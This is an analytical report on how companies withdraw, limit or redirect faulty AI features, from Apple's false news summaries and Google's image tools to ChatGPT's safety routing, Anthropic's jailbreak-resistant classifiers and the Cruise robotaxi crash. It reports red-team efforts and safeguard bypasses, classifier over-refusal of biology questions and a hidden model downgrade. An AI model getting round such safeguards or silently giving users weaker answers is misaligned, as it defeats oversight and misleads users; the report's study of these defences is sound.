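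Google had accepted this reasoning in 2024, when it wrote that it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one and prefers changes that cover broad groups of searches. Blocking phrases can still make sense in an emergency, since it takes effect immediately while engineers build something broader. The Guardian's test shows that the broader protection wasn't fully working when Google blocked the phrases.

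A warning beside the answer is a less drastic measure than switching the feature off. Google says its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. But Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, another Guardian investigation, found that the company was playing these warnings down.

AI Overviews were still part of Google Search in August 2026, when *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) mentioned them among the company's many AI products. Google's 2024 explanation doesn't list the health subjects it excludes or give a separate error rate for health, so outsiders have to test the limits one search at a time, as the Guardian did.

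### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts from one app into a line or two on an iPhone's lock screen. The feature was optional and worked only on the latest phones. The summary of a news alert appeared under the news organisation's logo, so a reader could easily mistake Apple's words for the publisher's.

In December 2024, some BBC readers received an Apple news summary with the false news that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison (2024) wrote about the error on 14 December and noted that the feature had also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested".

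Both errors are easy to understand, because a headline already leaves out most of the story and the summary shortens it further. "Arrest warrant" and "arrested" look similar but describe very different events. Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, and concluded that language models should not summarise headlines without human review. Such review would hardly be possible here, since each phone generates its own summaries from the alerts it receives.

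| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 14 December 2024 | The BBC complains to Apple about the Mangione alert |
| 3 January 2025 | An alert says that Luke Littler has won the world darts final before he has played it |
| 6 January | Apple responds publicly for the first time, promising an update to make clear when AI has written a summary |
| 16 January | Apple announces that it will suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps. The test version of its next update, iOS 18.3, already does so |
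| 27 January | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to everyone |
| September 2025 | News summaries return in iOS 26, with a warning that they may change the meaning of a headline |

Apple's first response would have kept the feature running with a clearer label. Critics rightly objected that this didn't go far enough. Readers would know from the label that a headline might be false, but they would still have to open the story to find out, and most people glance at alerts to avoid doing that.

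Further errors increased the pressure on Apple. Another summary under the BBC's logo falsely claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). A false summary of Washington Post alerts may have finally prompted Apple to change its plan. The newspaper's technology columnist reported that error shortly before the change, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

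After the update, people saw each alert as their news app had written it. This was a good fallback because the original headlines already existed, and readers lost only the convenience of having several combined. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics. Apple also added a notice that the feature was still in testing and could make mistakes, and let users turn summaries off for a single app from the lock screen, Silicon Republic reported.

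The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No summariser can meet that standard, and testing could not prove that it had been met. Apple could instead have published how often the summaries changed the meaning of a headline, and promised to restore them only once that rate fell below a stated limit. When Apple brought the summaries back, it warned readers to be careful but did not say how careful they needed to be.

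### What the system update cost

Apple's switch was slower than Google's but harder to bypass with unusual wording, because it applied to a whole category of apps. However, it turned off summaries for entertainment apps as well as news apps, and it missed news that arrived some other way, such as a headline in a friend's message.

The delay came partly from the way Apple delivered the change. The public release came eleven days after the announcement, and then each owner had to install it. Suppose each affected phone without the update had the same chance of getting it every day, and half had it after two weeks. The average wait would be 14 days divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 20 days. Adding the 11 days before release, the average phone would have kept summarising news for about 31 days after Apple decided to stop. On these assumptions, delivering the change took about as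 long as deciding to make it, which took Apple 33 days after the complaint.

A remote switch would have removed nearly all of the second delay. It can work even when the model runs on the phone, because the phone could check a setting on Apple's servers once a day, like the feature flag in the pharmacy chain's app. In its statement, Apple didn't explain why it used an update instead.

If the summaries never left the phone, Apple would also have had trouble detecting faulty ones. Google can search its own records for every overview about liver tests, but Apple would have had no record of its summaries. This is good for privacy, but it means Apple would have had to rely on screenshots and complaints. It could have made up for this by running large news organisations' published headlines through the same model every day and having people check a sample.

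Readers could turn the summaries off and Apple could withdraw them, but the BBC, whose reputation the errors damaged, could only complain or stop sending alerts. A switch that let each publisher exclude its own app would have let the BBC act in December, while Apple was still deciding what to do about everyone else.

### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added its image model Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, a user zoomed in on a place, clicked "Create image" to capture the current view, and typed a description of what to change. Horowitz (2026) suggested in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* picturing a community garden on an empty lot, or a city as it looked a century ago.

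People who investigate wars and disasters use Google Earth to check whether a photograph shows the place it is said to show, and they saw that the new button could produce convincing fakes of the same views. The Straits Times reported in *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) that journalists from the news agency AFP had used it to make fake images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, said people were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools.

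Google first replied that the images carried an invisible watermark and that its policies banned misinformation. Neither helps much if someone sees a picture on social media and doesn't think to check it. The next day Google withdrew the feature, saying that users had shared images that appeared to break its rules. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google promised "stronger guardrails" but didn't specify them.

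The episode lasted less than 30 hours. Android Authority (2026) published its launch story at 8:30 a.m. New York time on 30 July, and PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* reported the withdrawal by 2 p.m. the next day. The maps themselves stayed up, so people who used Google Earth for its original purpose lost nothing.

It is not known whether anyone at Google tested for this before launch. WNYC reported that Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the Washington Post, asked on the first day "how or if this idea was red teamed internally". Google had said it had safeguards against harmful images, but journalists at 404 Media got past them and added a homeless encampment to part of Los Angeles, according to FlowingData. Google did not mention any earlier review in its withdrawal statement. If a red team did examine the feature, either it did not try requesting a bomb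 crater or someone judged the result acceptable.

The risk was foreseeable. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly shaken the markets in 2023, and early in the US war with Iran, an altered satellite image of a destroyed American base drew millions of views. But people made those fakes without the feature, which weakens the case against it. Anyone can still take a screenshot of a satellite map and give it to another image generator. The withdrawal meant that Google Earth no longer offered the tool itself, and it made faking less convenient, which probably helps most against casual users.

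GeoConfirmed went further and said that disinformation was perhaps the tool's only practical use. This seems too strong, since planners and architects often want to show how a street would look with more trees. But they don't need the image to pass for a real satellite photograph. Google could still serve them if it made the images look like drawings or printed a visible label across them, and turned the feature off in war zones.

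### Meta's Instagram tool

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a generated picture. Meta turned this function on by default for all such accounts, and people who objected had to opt out. Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

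The campaign group Public Citizen called the function an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask for consent first. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users on 9 July to opt out. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was still considering what to do.

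Meta removed the function the next day. Stan (2026) wrote in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that the function lasted a week, but according to the times in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), it lasted 76 hours and 40 minutes. This was another partial switch-off, because the rest of Muse Image kept working.

Meta had defended the tool by pointing to protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Those protections don't address consent. An actor may object to appearing in a stranger's picture even if it is a pleasant one, and a filter that examines only the picture can't detect whether the person in it agreed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the technical post published at launch, reports that the model ranked second in a public comparison of image quality. It describes an invisible watermark but no review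 of privacy or consent. Meta may have held one privately, but if so, it either missed the objection or decided to go ahead anyway.

Switching off the tool didn't delete the pictures people had already downloaded. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) points out that it was uncertain whether Meta would keep or delete earlier images, even for people who had opted out. A plan for stopping an image generator therefore also has to cover the images it has already made. Meta could have deleted the copies on its own servers and told the people who appeared in them.

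### What set the time to stop

The four cases lost time in different places.

| Feature | Finding the fault | Deciding | Making the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews on liver tests | Unknown, but it took a newspaper's investigation | Unclear from public reports | Probably very quick for the blocked phrases |
| Apple's news summaries | Weeks at most after the first errors | 33 days from the complaint | 11 days to release, then as long as each owner took to install it |
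| Google Earth's image generator | Hours | About a day | Less than a day |
| Meta's Instagram tool | A day or two | One to two days | Less than a day |

The main difficulty with the liver test errors was detecting them. Google could block the phrases at fault on its own servers once it knew which they were, but readers had no sign that anything was wrong. A faster off switch would have made little difference, but regular checks by clinicians could have found the problem before a newspaper did.

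Apple took more than a month to decide to turn off one category of summaries, although it knew about the fault early and the BBC could show the false alert next to the true story. The company had promoted its new AI features heavily, and withdrawing one would have looked like an admission that it wasn't ready. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that technology firms feel huge pressure to be first with new features. That pressure also makes it harder to withdraw one. OpenAI, by contrast, restored a whole earlier version of GPT-4o within days, which was a much larger operation.

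Google and Meta decided quickly in July 2026 partly because they had little to lose. Hardly anyone could have relied on buttons that were one and three days old, and the main products worked without them. The critics also had large audiences and could show the problem in a single picture. Withdrawing AI Overviews from all health searches would have been a far bigger step for Google, because the feature had been part of its most important product for more than a year and a half.

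How quickly a company responds to an outcry is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects its users. An outcry tends to come when the harm is easy to see and falls on people with influence, such as actors, broadcasters and investigators. The patient who was shown a misleading range for liver tests had no union to complain for her, and didn't know there was anything to complain about.

The fast withdrawals also reflect poorly on the release gates. Outsiders found both faults within days using only the product, so a few hours of testing with a satellite analyst or an actors' representative before launch would probably have found them too. Neither fault was so rare that only a staged rollout could have caught it.

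A rule agreed in advance can speed up the decision to suspend a feature, even when the company is reluctant. Apple could have decided before launch that one confirmed false headline under a publisher's name would suspend summaries for that publisher, and that three would suspend them for all news apps. A mistaken suspension would have done little harm, since readers would have seen the original headlines. With that rule and a remote switch, Apple would have stopped summarizing the BBC's alerts within about a day of its complaint in December, three weeks before a summary announced the result of a darts final that had not yet been played.

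## Redirecting risky conversations: ChatGPT's safety routing and Anthropic's classifiers

Google and Apple switched their features off for a subject or a type of app. A chatbot company can also leave the chatbot running and send only the risky messages to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began doing this with emotional conversations in ChatGPT, using a model it considered more careful. With its newest Claude models, Anthropic sends requests that might help with weapons or cyberattacks to a less capable model. Both systems use a classifier to pick out the messages. When dangerous messages are very rare, most of the messages a classifier flags come from innocent people.

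### How ChatGPT's safety routing worked

GPT-5 came with a router, software that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. On 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that the router would also send a conversation to a reasoning model when it detected signs of "acute distress", whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason about its safety rules before they reply. In its tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick.

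Testing began later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router judged each message separately and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, is much broader than acute distress. Someone writing a eulogy, for example, may be in no danger.

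Many paying users were furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one subscriber complained that they were paying for GPT-4o but couldn't lock a chat to it. They found the substitute more limited and wanted a way to opt out.

The complaint about secrecy was fair, because OpenAI could easily have labeled each redirected reply without making anyone less safe. The case for an opt-out is weaker, because some of the people most attached to GPT-4o were probably among those the router was meant to protect.

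On 3 October, OpenAI's router began sending conversations involving distress to GPT-5 Instant, the company's fast chat model, instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress and found that it now did as well as the reasoning model on these conversations. GPT-5 Instant also answers sooner, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI published results for the retrained model on 27 October. It estimated that replies falling short of its rules had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores from automated tests, where a higher score means more replies complied with its rules.

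| Test | GPT-5 Instant in August | GPT-5 Instant in October |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Messages showing an intention to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The largest gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. The clinicians' ratings described earlier are more useful for judging the router because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which many redirected users had chosen.

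But all these results measure only the model that receives the redirected messages. OpenAI published no figure for how many messages from people in distress the router caught, or how many ordinary ones it redirected by mistake. Suppose the new model gives half as many bad replies as the old one, and the router catches 60% of the messages from people in distress. Bad replies to those people would then fall by only 30%, assuming the missed messages were as hard to answer as the rest.

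### What replaced the routing

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, Go. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that this also ended distress routing. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, now the default for these users, scored better on safety tests. It also had commercial reasons, since reasoning models cost more to run and, a source told WIRED, their slowness had reduced the number of daily users.

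Making the default model safer is a better solution than routing if the improvement is real. A safer default also protects people a router can miss because they hide their distress or express it in an unusual way, and it doesn't single anyone out by mistake. OpenAI's own finding in October that GPT-5 Instant matched the reasoning model supports the change, though the company could have made a stronger case by publishing results for real conversations before and after it removed the router.

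OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which removed the main cause of the complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that only 0.1% of users still chose it every day by then, but some of them protested strongly. In May, OpenAI described a different approach, safety summaries, which carry relevant context about self-harm and harm to others from one conversation to another because a risk may become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so a summary made in error should do an innocent user little harm.

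ChatGPT's ordinary chats moved to GPT-6 models in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that month don't mention distress routing, so it is unclear whether paying users' messages still go through it.

OpenAI has also used redirection against cyberattacks. In early 2026 it sent suspicious requests in Codex, its coding tool, from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first only a test version of the tool told users about the switch, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. With GPT-5.6, released in the summer, OpenAI instead holds suspicious requests about cybersecurity or biology for a second automated check and shows users a message explaining the delay. Users can wait or choose a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling them.

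### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Anthropic developed its classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of what the classifier should allow and block. The list allows recipes for mustard but not recipes for mustard gas. A Claude model uses the list to write many sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. When new attacks appear, the company can change the list and retrain the classifier without retraining the chatbot.

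The tests focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. These are more dangerous than a trick that works once because someone building a weapon would need many answers. The 2025 results come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, and the 2026 results from its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Version tested | Design | Result |
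|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000 | Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the system refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run |
| Improved version, 2025 | 10,000 computer-generated attacks, with and without the classifiers | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7% |
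| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions | Four people got all eight answered, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage version, 2026 | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on eight questions, plus a month of real traffic | One serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The system flagged 0.05% of requests and added about 1% to computing costs |

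In the 2025 automated test, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In the public demonstration, however, the system held for five days before four people beat it in the last two. They had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, but real attackers have more than a week.

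The 2026 version checks requests in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot already produces as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computing power, so it can monitor every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

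*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a weakness as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The previous generation had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, and the new version had one in 198,000. The new rate is almost four times lower, but one weakness is very little evidence of an improvement. At the old rate, testers would have expected 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the prize programme had also found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

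The fall in mistaken refusals also calls for caution. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with its original system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison flagged only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the drop. The reduction in computing power is more impressive, since the new classifiers need less than a twentieth of what that previous-generation system used.

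### Why most alarms are false

An accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
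| 9,999,900 harmless requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Catching the one harmful request the classifier missed would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000, a hundredth of the current rate.

OpenAI makes the same point about detecting distress by comparing it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But distress is far more common than weapon-building. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 5,000 in 10 million. The same classifier would catch 4,950 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

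The company therefore has to choose a response it would be willing to give the 10,000 innocent people. If it closed their accounts or reported them to the police, it would seriously harm a hundred innocent people for every dangerous one it caught. Sending one message to a slightly weaker model is a minor nuisance by comparison. A mild fallback also lets the company make the classifier more sensitive, so it misses fewer dangerous requests.

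### When a second check helps

A second check can be slower and more expensive because it examines only the flagged requests. In the example, suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. About 94 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so nearly a third are now correct, but the system misses five more harmful requests.

This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both classifiers may wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's question because it mentions a dangerous virus. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the first's false alarms, 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

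Adding a second stage also lets the first flag requests much more readily. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, or 550,000 in every 10 million. The full system flagged only about 5,000 of those. At that setting, the probe alone would have blocked 110 times as many requests.

Account information can also serve as evidence. OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky ones. If one in 1,000 requests from such accounts is harmful, instead of one in 100,000, about half of the classifier's alarms will be correct. However, a security engineer's legitimate work can trigger the classifier every day, so a history of alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

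### What Claude users get when a classifier fires

Anthropic's newest models usually pass a flagged request to an older or less capable model. The details depend on the subject of the request, and Anthropic explains them in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
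|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques for cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation continues with the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. If the weaker model's safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer until they change it.

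The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user's question was harmless.

Developers who build products on Claude get a refusal for a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. As with Microsoft's content filter, a careless developer can miss the refusal signal, and customers may then see an empty reply. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, including those about biology, to discourage people from testing its safeguards in bulk. It chose to charge in subjects where it measures few false alarms, but any innocent users it flags there still pay.

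### The cost of a wide safety margin

The low false-alarm rate from the 2026 tests doesn't apply to Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers. In early data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, up to one session in 20 involved at least one fallback.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin, and at launch it blocked almost all questions about biology. It argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The fallback thus helped Fable 5 pass the release gate, but made the model less useful to biologists and to people who wanted help understanding a blood test.

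In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't publish how many more it missed than the old one.

A redirect protects people only if the second model is worse at the dangerous task. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same flaws. This is a good argument that the bypass did little harm, but it also means that redirecting those requests to Opus 4.8 would have prevented very little.

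The US government took the bypass more seriously and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

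### Whether to tell the user

Fable 5 launched with one redirect that users couldn't see, which gave them a less capable model if they asked for help with certain work on advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, and AI researchers were angry when they found it. The next day the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the switch visible, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

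Silently switching to a weaker model misleads innocent users, who may be most of the people affected. A researcher who gets a poor answer may abandon a good idea without knowing that a weaker model wrote it. Users also can't report a false alarm they never saw, so the company loses an easy way to find its mistakes. The best argument for secrecy is that a notice helps attackers, who learn that the classifier has caught them and can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. But attackers can often guess from the quality of the answers that something has changed.

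A company can limit the help it gives attackers by naming the general subject without revealing which words triggered the classifier. It can also watch for accounts that keep rewording a blocked request.

### Refusing, redirecting or handing over to a person

A refusal requires the fewest resources and gives a would-be attacker the least help. It is also the hardest response on innocent users, and someone considering suicide may feel rejected. A redirect still gives the user an answer, but a sudden change of tone could upset someone who has been confiding in the chatbot for an hour.

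A human reviewer can ask what the user is trying to do and notice things a classifier can't. But people are slow and expensive, and the user may not want a stranger to read the conversation. If the 10 million requests in the example arrived in one day and each alarm took three minutes to review, the company would need 505 hours of review, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The second check would leave only about 294 alarms, which two people could handle. Staffing is harder for users in distress, because thousands of the alarms would be real and each might need an hour. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis helplines instead, so they have to contact the helpline themselves.

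The three responses also behave differently when the classifier itself is down.

| Response | If the system fails open | If the system fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The most capable model answers dangerous requests unchecked | Nobody gets an answer |
| Redirect | The most capable model answers dangerous requests unchecked | Everyone gets the fallback model, if it has room |
| Hand over to a person | Nobody in danger reaches a person | Everyone joins the queue, and people in danger wait behind those who aren't |

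Redirecting is the only one of the three that lets a company fail closed without stopping the service. The company should fail closed for weapons and cyberattacks, because a few hours with a weaker model will inconvenience most users only slightly. But the fallback model needs a lot of spare capacity. If it normally handles 5% of sessions, failing closed would multiply its traffic by 20. Under Anthropic's current rules for developers, a flagged request gets a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

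Two stages allow a more precise response. If only the second classifier failed, the system could redirect only the requests the probe flagged, about 5.5% of the traffic Anthropic measured. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public guides don't cover what happens when a classifier stops working, so customers can't tell which response they would get.

If the classifier that detects distress stops working, failing closed by sending everyone to a helpline would overwhelm the helpline, as much smaller demand overwhelmed NEDA's. The chatbot could instead send every message to the more careful model and show a crisis number on the screen until the classifier works again.

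## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis: when the fallback causes the harm

A chatbot that fails closed gives its users a weaker answer or none at all. A driverless car's fallback is usually to pull over or stop where it is, and both can hurt people. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath when it should have stayed still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, stood at junctions waiting for a person to confirm that they could go, and many stayed there when they should have moved.

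### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't carry on, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which in practice means stopping somewhere. California's rules define this as "a low-risk operating condition" that the car resorts to automatically if its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't take over when asked. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal. The engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

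Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the 2023 crash, with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. The annex lists five levels of fault and what a Cruise car could do at each.

| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to base |
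| 3 | A fault that could affect driving | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This order makes sense for a broken car, because a car that can do less should try to drive less far. But the levels describe only the car's condition, not the road around it. After a collision, separate software chose whether to pull over or stay put. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which side took the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

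In many cases the car pulled over, with good reason. A car that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, and another vehicle may hit it. San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Koopman suggests that public criticism of such cases may have pushed Cruise towards a car that moved out of the way.

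### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which was empty. The Nissan's driver fled. The table gives times relative to when the Cruise car hit her.

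| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
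| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | It detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others, and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. To avoid her completely, the Cruise car would have had to command braking the instant she landed in its lane. Koopman thinks this conclusion is too lenient, because the car had been tracking both her and the Nissan before they collided. The software predicted paths for the two that could have met, but it considered only whether either would enter the Cruise car's lane. The car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

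There is no such dispute about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The car's software misjudged where the car had hit the woman. It didn't need to recognise her as a person, because it treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, which is a sensible precaution. To locate an impact, the software used the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

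A second error then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misclassifying the collision. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, so the wheel fault may have saved the woman from being dragged much farther.

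### Which rule would have kept the car still

Cruise corrected its collision detection software and said the car would have remained stationary with the update. The update fixes the error Cruise found, but another unusual crash could cause a different one.

Koopman proposes a more general rule that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified, even if it annoys other drivers. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited for them, they could have told it to stay put.

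The delay would do little harm. If a fleet had 1,000 minor collisions a year and each car waited one minute for a person to look, the cars would block lanes for a total of about 17 more hours a year. A waiting car might get hit from behind, but it would be there only briefly, usually with its hazard lights on. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, warned that moving after a collision can itself cause another crash.

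### The suspension and the recall

Cruise's engineers and safety staff understood the main facts by the next day. On 3 October they asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

The record could not support that. This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly one per million miles to one per 200 million. Cruise needed about three more weeks of simulations and reviews of old driving data to reach a better estimate, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such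 collision every three and a half months to three years.

On the same assumptions, the chance of another such collision in the 23 days between the executives' decision and the shutdown was between 2% and 20%. The executives might reasonably have thought that too low to justify stopping the whole service, but they had no estimate at the time. Instead of grounding the fleet, Cruise could have tried a partial switch-off that made every car stay still after a collision until a person had looked at the scene.

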